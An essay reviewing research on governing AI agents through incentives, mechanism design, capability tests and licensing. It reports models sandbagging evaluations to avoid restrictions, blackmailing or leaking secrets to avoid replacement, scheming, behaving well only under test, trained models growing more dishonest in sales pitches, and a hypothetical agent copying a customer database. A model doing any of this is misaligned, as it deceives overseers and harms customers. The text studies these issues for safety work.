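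To measure honesty, El and Zou used GPT-4o to compare each message with the product description, biography or article it was based on, and had people check its verdicts. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain | Dishonest messages before | Dishonest messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
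| Sales | Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one example, the untrained model wrote nothing about the material of a watch case, while the model trained with text feedback called it soft, flexible silicone, a detail the product description did not mention. El and Zou note that such a claim could violate the US ban on deceptive trade practices. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful, so rewriting the prompt may not be enough for a retailer to prevent such claims.

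The increase in misleading sales pitches is small in absolute terms. Llama made three more per thousand, which the paper's abstract reports as a relative increase of 14 per cent. The abstract pairs this with a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 per cent. Success and dishonesty did not always go together. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate and hardly sold any better. El and Zou's claim that competition "consistently erodes alignment" is too strong for their own table, though five of its six rows point that way.

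Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), which would be very unlikely by chance. A retailer therefore has a commercial reason to want this training. Both models would have failed the limit of one false statement in a thousand even before the training.

Training in this experiment made winning pitches more likely, and some of those pitches were false. The sellers' interest in sales was enough to make the models less honest, whether or not a model can have an interest of its own. The reward was a training signal, not an offer to the models, so the experiment leaves open whether a finished agent would change its behavior in response to an announced penalty.

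### Kolt's case against incentives for AI agents

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives would work on AI agents. Employers, clients and shareholders have long had to control people who act on their behalf, and Kolt groups their methods, all developed for humans, into incentives, monitoring and enforcement. A bonus that ties an employee's income to the employer's success works because the employee wants the income. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots maximise whatever people program them to maximise and need not care about money. In Kolt's view, AI agents arguably lack the self-interest that incentives act on.

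Designers could try to give AI agents interests of their own, but Kolt thinks this might make matters worse. The philosopher Matthew Oliver has argued that a program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. If the phone retailer's agent valued commissions paid into its own account, it would always have a reason to recommend the more expensive plan. An agent that valued its freedom could be deterred by the threat of losing it, but would also have a reason to resist shutdown.

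Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. They are meant to deter disloyalty, as when a company director knows what the shareholders want and does something else. An AI customer service agent that misstates the refund policy in an unusual case may instead have made a mistake, which a penalty would not correct because it doesn't teach the agent the policy.

Monitoring and enforcement are also difficult. An AI agent may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and people use it partly because it outperforms them at the task. A second AI agent could monitor the first, but it may fail in the same ways. Monitoring only detects misconduct, and the usual sanctions (fines, prison, disgrace) have no obvious deterrent effect on software. The owner can still switch the agent off, though that is expensive once a business depends on it.

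Nearly all of this concerns the AI agent itself, which comes last in the chain after the provider and the deployer. Providers and deployers are firms with money to lose. Kolt makes liability one of three principles for governing agents, along with visibility into what they do and attention to the interests of people other than the user. A footnote cites Lawrence Solum's observation that punishing corporations raises a similar difficulty. Fines still work on corporations because the people who run and own them mind losing money.

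The point about competence is also weaker for providers. Threatening an incapable agent achieves nothing, but threatening its provider might, because the provider decides how thoroughly to test the agent before selling it. If the provider pays for every wrong price, whatever the cause, it has a reason to find out when the agent gets prices wrong.

### Treating an agent as if it wanted something

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, by the economists Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris, requires only that an AI agent's behaviour be coherent enough to describe as the pursuit of some goal, which is a weaker condition than self-interest. The economists compare their task with that of an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without a satisfactory account of how a bidder's brain arrives at a bid.

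Suppose an agent chooses plan A over plan B, B over C, and A over C. An economist can give the plans the numbers 3, 2 and 1 and predict that the agent will always choose the plan with the highest number. If the agent chose C over A instead, no such numbers would exist, and a trader could charge it a cent for each swap from C to B, B to A and A back to C, and repeat the cycle indefinitely. An agent with coherent choices behaves as if it maximised something, whether or not it experiences wanting.

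Bergemann, Koh and Morris cite some evidence that language models come close to this. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT's choices in allocation problems often pass standard tests of consistency. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models' choices between pairs of options are more transitive, so circles like the one above are rarer. Bergemann, Koh and Morris expect commercial pressure to push agents further in this direction. They also allow a more literal reading, in which an agent's preferences are whatever its training reinforced.

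This answers part of Kolt's objection. An incentive works only if the agent has an objective, but that objective need not be selfish. A charity will change its plans to win a grant, even though nobody there keeps the money. Similarly, an agent instructed to sell phone contracts sells more when it has access to the price database, so access could serve as a reward for an agent that has no use for money.

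An agent can be coherent without responding to any incentive a regulator can offer. A thermostat that always turns the heating on below 20 degrees is coherent, but no fine will move its threshold to 18. The formal model in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* adds the designer's reward to the agent's own payoff, and so assumes that the agent responds to the reward. Consistency tests do not check this assumption. A prohibition enforced by a filter does not depend on the agent responding to rewards.

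*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* also acknowledges that a model's measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and suggests reading the results as conditional on the prompt. In the phone example, the retailer writes the prompt, so a mechanism aimed at the model must also bind the retailer.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, a position paper from January 2026, goes further and argues that AI agents can already have goals that conflict with those of whoever delegates to them. It treats scheming, the covert pursuit of such a goal, as a familiar incentive problem. It classes scheming as hidden action when an agent is already secretly working against its principal, and as hidden information when the agent behaves well until it has gained enough trust to act against the principal. The paper responds to doubts about whether these agents are rational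 by pointing out that developers explicitly train them to optimise an objective.

The position paper's main evidence comes from simulated workplaces. Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that models from every developer they tested sometimes blackmailed people or leaked secrets when that was the only way to reach a goal or avoid replacement. According to the position paper, the misbehaviour could be avoided only if the model faced neither a conflict of goals nor a threat to itself. This challenges the view that nothing is ever at stake for a model, because the models' conduct changed with what they stood to lose in the simulation.

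This still falls some way short of a working incentive. The paper illustrates the theory with an employer who cannot see how hard a gold miner works. A $100 bonus, paid only for a good find, raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because the miner likes money and dislikes digging, and the paper does not identify an equivalent of either for a language model. It concedes that a "contract" with a model is ill-defined, and that rewards in training have not stopped self-preservation goals from emerging.

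### What would decide between them

An experiment on the phone retailer's agent could distinguish between the two views. The experimenter would first ask the agent how much it costs to leave a contract early. If the agent can't answer correctly, its failure to disclose the fee reflects a lack of competence, not a response to incentives. If it can, the experimenter would count how often it omits the fee when a customer is about to sign.

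The experimenter then announces a consequence that bears on the agent's objective, for instance that the agent will lose its next ten customers each time it omits the fee. The experimenter carries this out and varies the number of customers lost. An agent that behaves like a maximiser should omit the fee less often as the loss grows, and rewording the announcement should make no difference. If Kolt is right, the size of the loss should not affect how often the agent omits the fee.

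The experiment also needs a version in which the agent loses customers for mentioning the fee. A model might become more honest merely because the word "penalty" tends to appear near honest behaviour in its training data. That model would become more honest in this version too, whereas a maximiser would become less honest.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, came fairly close to this by giving language models different payoffs in a game about regulation. One copy of a model played a user who could trust an AI system or refuse it, a second played a developer who could comply with safety rules or ignore them, and a third played a regulator who could enforce the rules or be lenient. The copies could not communicate. All three were GPT-4o in some games and Mistral Large in others.

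The payoffs were numbers in the prompt. If the user trusts the system, a developer earns 3.5 by complying. Ignoring the rules earns it 2.5 under a strict regulator and 4 under a lenient one, so complying is the better choice only if the regulator is strict. A regulator receives a bonus for catching an unsafe developer, and Buscemi and colleagues varied the size of that bonus.

GPT-4o's regulators enforced more often as the bonus rose, as they should if they respond to incentives. However, regulators received the bonus only when the user trusted the system, and GPT-4o's users mostly refused. In one setting, trusting a safe system was worth 4 to the user, trusting an unsafe one was worth 0.8, and refusing was worth nothing. A user maximising these payoffs would always trust the system, but GPT-4o's users tended to refuse when regulation was expensive. Buscemi and colleagues suspect that the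 model was drawing on text in its training data about public distrust of AI.

In single-round games, the two models also reacted in opposite ways to the same rule change. When users could see the regulator's reputation and base their trust on it, GPT-4o's players became more trusting and more compliant, while Mistral Large's users refused to trust, its developers ignored the rules and its regulators stopped enforcing them. Both outcomes are equilibria when the cost of regulation is low, so perfectly rational players could end up in either. The models became more alike when the same three players met for ten rounds. Buscemi and colleagues report that, with both models, users showed mixed or fairly high trust without the reputation scheme but withheld trust when it was in place. GPT-4o's developers and regulators still followed a different course, starting cooperatively and then becoming less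 so, whereas Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and recovered.

Both models date from 2024, and losing points had no consequences for either. The game tested how well a model plays a self-interested character, not whether it has interests of its own. Even so, a regulator that had tested its reputation scheme on GPT-4o in single rounds would have expected more compliance, but would have got less with Mistral Large.

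## Can an AI agent be made to reveal what it is able to do?

The models in Buscemi and colleagues' game lost nothing by playing badly. A licensing exam may be different, because the regulator uses an agent's score to decide which tools and customers the agent gets. If a high score brings tighter restrictions, an agent can get more access by failing some questions. AI researchers call deliberate underperformance on an evaluation sandbagging.

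Language models have hidden their abilities in experiments. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris cite work by Meinke and colleagues (2024) and OpenAI (2024) in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would trigger restrictions or unlearning (training that removes a capability). They also cite van der Weij and colleagues (2025), who found that a model can fail tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping its scores on tests of general ones. Kovarik et al., in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), warn that a system can also behave well during a test and differently afterwards. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this by switching temporarily to a low-emission mode when they detected an emissions test.

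An agent can sandbag without understanding why doing so benefits it. Developers retrain or remove models when they detect misconduct, so only undetected misconduct persists. Bergemann, Koh and Morris point out that repeated selection favours models that misbehave only when oversight is weak. In a preliminary paper dated September 2026, they work out what a designer can still achieve with such agents. The paper contains theorems and deliberately simple examples, but no experiments.

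### What the agent knows and which tests it can pass

Suppose the phone retailer has a second agent, which corrects errors in customers' accounts. In the model, the agent's type *t* has four parts:

- *A*[*t*], the actions it can carry out, such as changing one entry or rebuilding a whole account.
- *u*[*t*], its payoff, which gives the value it places on each action in each state of the world. The state θ is whatever makes an action right or wrong, here the actual fault in the account.
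- *h*[*t*], its belief about how likely each state is before it looks.
- π[*t*], its information, meaning how closely the signal it gets when it looks depends on the true state.

The first and last parts make up its capability, and the payoff is its alignment.

A test can establish some of what an agent is able to do, because an agent that can only change single entries in an account cannot pass a test that requires rebuilding the account. An agent that can rebuild accounts, however, can pretend that it only knows how to change entries. Bergemann, Koh and Morris express this asymmetry as a verification order, in which *t* ⊵ *t̂* means that type *t* can pass every test that type *t̂* can. In their main illustration, this holds when *t* can take every action that *t̂* can and has information at least as good, meaning that *t* could reproduce the signals of *t̂* by adding noise to its own.

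The order is less favourable to the designer for aims than for capabilities. Two agents with the same capabilities can pass as each other however much their payoffs differ, so a test of this kind can prove that an agent is capable but not that its aims are good. The order also depends on the available testing technology. The paper cites Tice and colleagues (2024), who found that injecting a little noise into a model can expose capabilities it was hiding, which would rule out some lies. But Jang and colleagues (2026) found that models can resist training meant to draw out a capability by never trying the behaviour that the training would reward.

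The designer first commits to a mechanism, and then events run in this order:

1. The agent, which knows its type, reports a type that it can pass as. The report may be a test score, an interview answer, a request for permission or its conduct during a trial period.
2. The mechanism recommends a plan, which assigns an action to each signal the agent might receive.
3. The agent receives its private signal. In the example, it opens the account and sees what looks wrong.
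4. The agent takes any action it is capable of, whether or not the plan recommends it.
5. The agent gets its own payoff from the action plus a reward, which may depend on its report, the action and the state.

A reward of minus infinity represents a prohibition that the agent cannot get round. Obedience means acting as the mechanism recommends after reporting.

### Lying first and disobeying afterwards

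In the two-cost example at the start, a firm that lied about its costs still had to deliver the effort it had agreed to. An AI agent chooses its action after the report, so it can lie and then disobey. A rule that deters lying alone and disobeying alone can still fail to deter an agent from doing both.

Suppose the account agent is either weak or strong. A weak agent can only change entries. A strong one can also rebuild accounts and copy the customer database to an outside server. Copying is worth 5 to it, and it doesn't care about anything else except the designer's rewards. If the agent reports that it is strong, the designer pays it 3 for rebuilding accounts and blocks copying. If it reports that it is weak, the designer pays it 2 for changing entries and leaves the block off, because a weak agent could not copy the database anyway. A strong agent then faces these payoffs:

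| Report | If it obeys | If it takes its best available action |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong" | 3 | 3 |
| "Weak" | 2 | 5 |

A strong agent that is honest gains nothing by disobeying, and one that means to obey loses 1 by lying. But if it claims to be weak and then copies the database, it gets 5. The incentive constraint therefore has to cover every lie together with every action that might follow it. Leaving out the private signal, it reads

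*u*[*t*](*a*(*t*)) + *r*(*t*, *a*(*t*)) ≥ *u*[*t*](*a*′) + *r*(*t̂*, *a*′)

for every type *t̂* that *t* can pass as and every action *a*′ that *t* can take. Here *a*(*t*) is the recommended action and *r* the reward.

In this case, the designer can fix the problem by blocking copying after either report. A weak agent loses nothing, since it couldn't copy the database in the first place. Bergemann, Koh and Morris use the same step in general, prohibiting after each report every action that the rule does not prescribe for the reported type. But the designer can only prohibit actions it knows about, and the model assumes a known, finite list of them. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which funded the paper, lists as an open problem how well safety mechanisms hold up if the AI can take actions nobody anticipated.

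Bergemann, Koh and Morris prove that the revelation principle still holds in this setting, for direct mechanisms in which each type reports truthfully, receives a plan it can carry out, and obeys. As in the licensing example, a deviation benefits the agent in the new mechanism only if it would have done so under the old procedure, but the agent can now deviate by disobeying as well as by lying.

This argument requires the verification order to be transitive, meaning that if type A can pass as type B, and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C. Suppose a strong agent could pass as medium and a medium agent could pass as weak, but a strong agent could not pass as weak. Under the old procedure, medium agents might have passed as weak to get some benefit. The direct mechanism would have to give that benefit to agents that report "medium", so strong agents, which could not get it before, could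 now claim it by passing as medium. Transitivity holds if a test result works like a certificate that an agent can withhold but cannot forge.

The principle does not guarantee that the truth will be useful to the designer. Agents also report honestly under a mechanism that treats them all the same whatever they report, since none gains by lying.

### Which behaviour rewards can produce

Suppose the designer wants the account agent to change one entry when the error is small and rebuild the account when the error is large. The designer can see which repair the agent makes but not the size of the error, so the reward for each repair must be the same in both cases. Suppose also that the agent prefers the opposite repairs, gaining 1 from rebuilding after a small error and 1 from changing an entry after a large one. To get the right repair for small errors, the designer must set the reward for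 changing an entry at least 1 higher than the reward for rebuilding. Large errors require the reverse, so no pair of rewards gets the right repair in both cases.

The general test is to let the agent swap its actions round, so that after the first signal it does what the plan prescribes for the second, after the second what the plan prescribes for the third, and so on back to the first. It still takes each action once, so the rewards add up to the same total and cannot discourage the swap. If the swap raises the agent's own total payoff, no rewards can make it obey. The contrary agent gets 0 in total by obeying and 2 by swapping. Bergemann, Koh and Morris also prove the converse, that suitable rewards exist if no such cycle, of any length, raises the total. With *a*ₖ for the action prescribed after signal *s*ₖ and *U* for the agent's expected payoff given the signal, the condition for every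 cycle of *K* signals is

Σₖ [*U*(*a*ₖ, *s*ₖ) − *U*(*a*ₖ₊₁, *s*ₖ)] ≥ 0, where *s*ₖ₊₁ returns to *s*₁ after the last signal.

They call this condition (O), for obedience. It applies within each report. Condition (T), for truth-telling, has the same form but applies across reports, with types swapping places. Let *G*(*t*, *t̂*) be what type *t* would expect to get from the rewards meant for *t̂*, if it took its own best action after each signal. Disobedience after a lie is therefore already in the number. The designer can add a bonus to each report, but if the types pose as one another in a circle, the bonuses cancel just as the rewards did. So for every cycle of types in which each can pass as the next,

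Σₖ [*G*(*t*ₖ, *t*ₖ) − *G*(*t*ₖ, *t*ₖ₊₁)] ≥ 0.

Suppose a careful agent and a hasty agent have equal capabilities, and each would get 3 from the rewards meant for the other but only 2 from its own. Their gains from honesty then sum to −2, and any bonus that keeps one of them honest makes lying more tempting for the other. A designer can produce a given pattern of behaviour with rewards that do not depend on the state if and only if condition (O) holds for every type and the designer can choose the rewards so that condition (T) also holds.

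The second condition is easier to meet when the private information is capability, because it counts only lies that an agent could get away with. If agents differ in strength and each can pass only as a weaker one, no circle of lies can form, since that would require a weaker agent to pose as a stronger one. Condition (T) then holds automatically, and a large enough bonus for demonstrated strength will always stop a strong agent from hiding it. Weaker agents can't claim the bonus because they fail the test. However, the bonus has to be something the agent wants, and Kolt would object on this point.

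A computer can use linear programming to check quickly whether a given policy meets both conditions. Finding the best policy takes much longer, because ten signals and ten actions already allow ten billion policies for a single type.

### What a reward can respond to

The contrary agent was beyond control only because the designer could not see the size of the error. If it could, it would reward the small repair after small errors and the large repair after large ones. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* sets out the possibilities according to how well the designer can measure the action and the state:

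| | State not measured | State measured roughly | State measured exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action not measured | Rewards achieve nothing | Rewards can draw out beliefs, as far as the rough measure can test them | Rewards can draw out the agent's beliefs, but not its aims or capabilities |
| Action measured roughly | Rewards for broad kinds of action | Rewards for rough performance | Rewards for broad kinds of action, varying with the state |
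| Action measured exactly | Rewards and bans for exact actions, the same in every state | Rewards for exact actions, adjusted for rough evidence about the state | The designer can price every action in every state and get exactly what it wants |

In the top right corner, the retailer eventually learns what was wrong with each account but never what the agent did about it. The retailer can get accurate diagnoses by paying for them, but an agent that diagnoses accurately may still copy the database. Software permissions belong in the bottom left corner. A filter that blocks account deletion does so every time, even when deletion is the right repair. Both of the following examples are in this corner, and in both the designer can only allow or forbid actions, so it cannot offer a bonus.

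### One limit for all, or one for each score?

Let θ now measure how extensive a repair the account needs, from 0 for none to 1 for a complete rebuild, with every value equally likely. The agent sees θ and chooses a repair *a*. The designer's loss is (*a* − θ)², so it wants the repair to match the need. The agent's loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)², so it prefers a repair that exceeds the need by *b*, its bias. Its capability *c* is the most extensive repair it can carry out. The designer cannot see θ, but it can cap the repair at *ā*.

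Changing the cap matters only when the agent is up against it, which happens when θ is greater than *ā* − *b*. For values of θ between *ā* − *b* and *ā*, the agent at the cap is doing too much, and a slightly higher cap makes this worse. Summed over those values, the loss grows at the rate *b*². For values of θ between *ā* and 1, the agent at the cap is doing too little, and a slightly higher cap reduces the loss at the rate (1 − *ā*)². The two effects balance when 1 − *ā* = *b*, so the ideal cap for an agent of known bias is 1 − *b*. An agent cannot exceed its own capability in any case, so its effective cap is min(*c*, 1 − *b*). (The derivation assumes that *b* is at most one half and no greater than *c*.)

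The designer doesn't know the agent's capability *c*, but it knows how the agent's bias *b* varies with capability, so a test score that revealed *c* would also reveal *b*. The agent can show any capability up to its own. Since it always wants to do more than the designer wants it to, it will show whichever capability gets it the loosest cap. It will therefore show its full capability only if showing more never brings a tighter cap.

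The table gives the ideal caps for two assumed cases, one where bias falls with capability (*b* = 0.5 − 0.4*c*) and one where it rises (*b* = 0.4*c* − 0.1).

| Capability *c* | Falling bias | Ideal cap | Rising bias | Ideal cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

When more capable agents are less biased, the ideal caps rise with capability, so a strong agent that failed questions on purpose would only get a tighter cap. A weak, more biased agent would prefer a looser cap but can't pass the test for it. The designer can therefore use the ideal caps and do as well as if it had known each agent's capability from the start.

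When bias rises with capability, an agent with *c* = 1 faces a cap of 0.70, and can get 0.78 by performing like an agent with *c* = 0.8. The ideal caps therefore give the strongest agents a reason to sandbag. Bergemann, Koh and Morris prove that the best caps in this case ignore the score. The designer sets one common cap *a*\*, which affects only the agents strong enough to exceed it, and chooses it so that

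(1 − *a*\*)² = the average of *b*² among agents with *c* > *a*\*.

If *c* is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1, the solution is about 0.75. Among agents with capabilities from 0.75 to 1, the average of *b*² is about 0.063, and its square root is 0.25.

At least with these numbers, having a cap reduces the designer's expected loss much more than fitting that cap to the agent does. With the strongest agent, the expected loss is 0.072 with no cap, 0.0547 under the common cap and 0.0540 under the ideal cap. Averaged over all the agents, the common cap achieves about 96 per cent of the improvement that a designer who fully knew their capabilities could get from caps.

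A designer who could offer bonuses would be able to do better still. If 0.8 and 1 were the only possible capabilities, the stronger agent would reduce its loss by about 0.025 by pretending to be the weaker one. Any bonus for a full score that was worth more than this to the agent would lead it to show its full capability and accept the cap of 0.70.

The paper also considers bias that is highest among agents of middling capability, on the view that a very powerful system might be aligned even if an intermediate one is not. In its example, capability is again spread evenly, from 0.5 to 1, and bias is 0.08 at both ends of that range and peaks at 0.48 in the middle. The best rule combines the two earlier ones. Agents between about 0.57 and 0.84 all get a cap of roughly 0.57. Above that range, the cap rises with the score and reaches 0.92 for an agent that proves full capability. A middling agent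 can't get the looser caps because it can't pass the harder tests.

### A lower average bias or a more certain one

In the second example, every agent is fully capable, and the designer is unsure only about its bias. The designer also chooses how to train the agent. One training method might produce a lower bias on average but leave more uncertainty about any particular agent's bias. Bergemann, Koh and Morris call a low average bias "mean alignment". They call a low variance "interpretability" because tools for examining models reduce the designer's uncertainty.

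An agent with no cap always chooses θ + *b*, so the designer's loss is *b*². The expected loss is the average of *b*², which equals the square of the mean bias plus the variance. A bias known to be 0.25 gives an expected loss of 0.0625. A bias equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35 has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.0225, so its expected loss is 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625. A designer who gives agents full discretion should therefore be indifferent between the two training methods.

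With a cap, it shouldn't. Asking the agent for its bias is no help, since any agent can claim to have a small one, and Bergemann, Koh and Morris prove that a single cap does at least as well as any menu of permissions, provided that no possible bias exceeds that cap. The best one is

*ā*\* = 1 − √(mean² + variance),

which is 0.75 for both training methods. But the expected loss is now about 0.042 for the certain bias and 0.038 for the uncertain one. The cap restrains the agent with a bias of 0.35 much more than the one with a bias of 0.05, so the designer gets most of the benefit of the good agent and only part of the harm from the bad one.

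A designer with a cap can therefore accept more uncertainty in return for a lower average bias. In the paper's example, a designer that gives full discretion chooses a training method with a mean bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of about 0.11, while one that will use the best cap prefers a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20.

Removing uncertainty about an agent's bias helps the designer more when the average bias is lower. If the standard deviation of the bias is 0.15, removing this uncertainty reduces the expected loss under the best cap by about 0.002 when the mean bias is 0.3, and by about 0.012 when the mean is 0.15. The reduction is larger for the better-aligned agent because it gets a looser cap, so the designer has more to lose from being wrong about it. Under full discretion, removing the uncertainty would reduce the expected loss by 0.0225 in both cases.

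If interpretability research produced a tool that measured a particular agent's bias, the designer could set the cap accordingly, and at worst could ignore the reading. For example, if the bias is either 0.05 or 0.35, knowing which would reduce the average loss from 0.038 to 0.034. One result seems to count against such research. When the mean bias is 0.31 and the standard deviation is already above about 0.22, a little more variance reduces the designer's loss. But the effect is tiny, since raising the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.25 reduces a loss of 0.058 by only about 0.0001. The result also concerns a change in the training method that leaves the mean the same, rather than learning about an agent that already exists.

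Press coverage has tended to present mechanism design as a way to do without such tools. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports "Reverse Game Theory" Push to Keep AI Agents in Check* (2026), the magazine described an approach that gives AI models reasons to behave well whatever is happening inside them, and said that existing alignment techniques did not seem to work very well. But Bergemann, Koh and Morris describe research on how models work internally as complementary to their own, and the calculation above puts a value on that research.

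To set the best cap, the designer must also know the mean and variance of the bias. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a designer who does not know how likely each state is and, in one version, knows only an upper limit on the bias. In that version, the best rule for the largest possible bias also protects the designer against every smaller one. This protection raises the average loss when the largest bias is rare or merely possible. If the designer in the example set its cap for a bias of 0.35, the cap would be 0.65, and the average loss would rise from 0.038 to 0.041.

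### Company policies that depend on test scores

Several AI companies already have policies that tie deployment to evaluations, and Bergemann, Koh and Morris treat these policies as mechanisms. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter demonstrations of safety as a model's potential for catastrophe grows. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold before deploying it. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a governance body to approve the safety case (the argument that the model is safe enough) before general release.

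All three policies impose stricter requirements on a model as its measured capability rises. This resembles the theory's case in which bias rises with capability, where a cap that tightens with the score gives a strong agent a reason to fail the test. The theory's remedy would be to apply the same restrictions whatever the score, set for the mix of agents strong enough to be affected by them. If bias instead falls with capability, the policies should give a model more access for proving its strength. The paper doesn't say which case is closer to the truth, so a company would have to measure bias in models whose capabilities it already knew.

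But the comparison is loose, because the companies' policies call for more safeguards at higher levels, and a powerful model with good safeguards may end up with as much access as a weak one. Under such a policy, a model gains from sandbagging only if it prefers to avoid the safeguards or the delay. Kovarik et al. recommend checking safety cases for this kind of flaw by treating the evaluation as a game and asking what a strategic system would do in it.

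The squared loss also describes catastrophe poorly, because it penalizes doing too much no more than doing too little. If excess counted four times as heavily, the equation for the ideal cap would become 4*b*² = (1 − *ā*)². Under rising bias, the ideal caps for agents with capabilities of 0.8 and 1 would fall from 0.78 and 0.70 to 0.56 and 0.40. The stronger agent would then gain about 0.11 by sandbagging, compared with 0.025 before. A company that is more worried about excess would therefore have ideal caps that reward sandbagging more.

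A company also has to stick to its policy after seeing the score. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen's *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* (2024) shows that without such commitment, testing helps only if the AI has imperfect recall, meaning that it can't remember whether it has already taken the test. Such an AI has to allow for any task being the test, while one that remembers knows when it can safely change its behaviour.

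One objection, published in a reply in the newsletter Knowledge Problem the same month as the paper, is that evaluation followed by deployment is "one slow loop, run once and left alone". The reply recommends systems that correct themselves continuously. Its example is electricity markets in which thermostats and water heaters bid for power every few minutes and the price rises when they try to draw too much. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households on the Olympic Peninsula, those on real-time prices saved 27 per cent on their bills, and peak demand fell by 15 to 17 per cent.

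The objection is fair, and Bergemann, Koh and Morris acknowledge that their model is static. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) has since extended the theory to agents that act repeatedly. But the electricity market works because a line overloaded at noon can recover by 12:05. If the retailer's agent has copied the customer database to an outside server, a higher price in the next round will not undo the copying, so the designer still needs to set a limit beforehand.

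Nobody knows yet how closely real agents follow the theory's predictions. In a related experiment, *The Confidence Game* (2026) found that an AI agent whose reports influenced whether a user delegated a task to it fell 18.1 per cent short of the best it could have done. An agent that imprecise might fail to sandbag when sandbagging would benefit it, but it might also sandbag when honesty is only slightly better for it. A designer should therefore make honesty better by a clear margin instead of relying on the agent to be honest when it is indifferent. In the sandbagging experiments that Bergemann, Koh and Morris cite, models underperformed when a high score brought restrictions. If the models were responding to that incentive, their scores should recover once they learn that every score brings the same restrictions, and an experimenter could test this with the same models and questions.

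## Can a licence keep non-compliant providers out of the market?

A regulator also has to deal with the opposite of sandbagging, where a provider tries to pass a test its agent should fail. If a licence is valuable enough, a provider may apply even though it knows its agent breaks the rules, hoping to pass by luck. To stop this, the regulator only has to influence the provider, so Kolt's doubts about incentives for software do not apply.

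*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) studies the same problem with drug companies. In its example, a clinical trial costs $10 million, and the regulator approves 80 per cent of effective drugs and 5 per cent of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective would lose $5 million on average, so it does not apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company would gain $40 million on average. If all the companies apply and there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 per cent of approved drugs do not work. If the regulator approved only 0.5 per cent of ineffective drugs, a company with an ineffective drug would lose $5 million on average even with approval worth $1 billion.

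The right pass rate therefore depends on how much money is at stake. Bates and colleagues checked simplified versions of the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming that trials cost $50 million in total. If a drug needs two successful trials, a placebo passes about once in 1,600 attempts. A company that submitted a placebo would lose $44 million on average if approval were worth $10 billion, but would gain $13 million if it were worth $100 billion. If one success in two trials were enough, the company would gain $444 million on average even with approval worth $10 billion. The FDA is usually stricter than this, though it approved the drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without.

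An AI exam costs far less than a clinical trial, so the cost of testing alone would deter hardly any providers, and the regulator has to charge a fee as well.

### A licence whose value depends on the evidence

In the scheme that Singh and colleagues propose for AI, the provider pays an entry fee *C* and picks a licence from a menu that the regulator has published. A licence is a function π. It turns the test evidence *Z* into permission to earn up to π(*Z*), for instance through a limit on the provider's share of the market. No licence is worth more than a cap *R*. The provider chooses before the test, so it is betting the fee on its agent's results. The menu should meet two conditions:

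- Under the deterrence condition, no non-compliant provider can expect to recover its fee. For every non-compliant evidence distribution *P* and every licence on the menu, E*ₚ*[π(*Z*)] ≤ *C*. Singh and colleagues call this "obedience".
- Under the participation constraint, every compliant provider can expect to make a profit. For every compliant distribution *Q*, at least one licence has an expected value above *C*.

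Singh and colleagues call the result a perfect market outcome if both conditions hold. The name slightly overstates the result, because the conditions determine who applies, and a compliant provider can still apply and fail.

Bates and colleagues had already shown that dividing a deterrent licence by the fee gives an e-value, a statistical measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is non-compliant. They also showed that if a regulator doesn't know how many bad products might enter, its menu gives the best worst-case result if and only if it meets the deterrence condition. If bad products are profitable, enough of them may enter to make the market worse than having no market. Singh and colleagues ask which definitions of a bad product a regulator can enforce with licences, whereas Bates and colleagues take the definition as given.

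### Which rules a licence can enforce

According to the paper, a menu meeting both conditions exists if and only if the non-compliant evidence distributions form a credal set, meaning a set that is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and closed (it contains its own boundary).

A menu can deter all the non-compliant distributions and no others only if those distributions form a closed, convex set. To see why the set must be convex, suppose a licence is worth 14 on average to one non-compliant provider and 10 to another. A third provider, which flips a coin before each answer to choose between the first two providers' models, gets 12 on average. If the fee is 15, the licence deters all three. The same reasoning applies to every licence on the menu, so a menu that deters two providers also deters any mixture of them. The set of deterred distributions is also closed, because if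 a sequence of expected values never exceeds *C*, neither does its limit.

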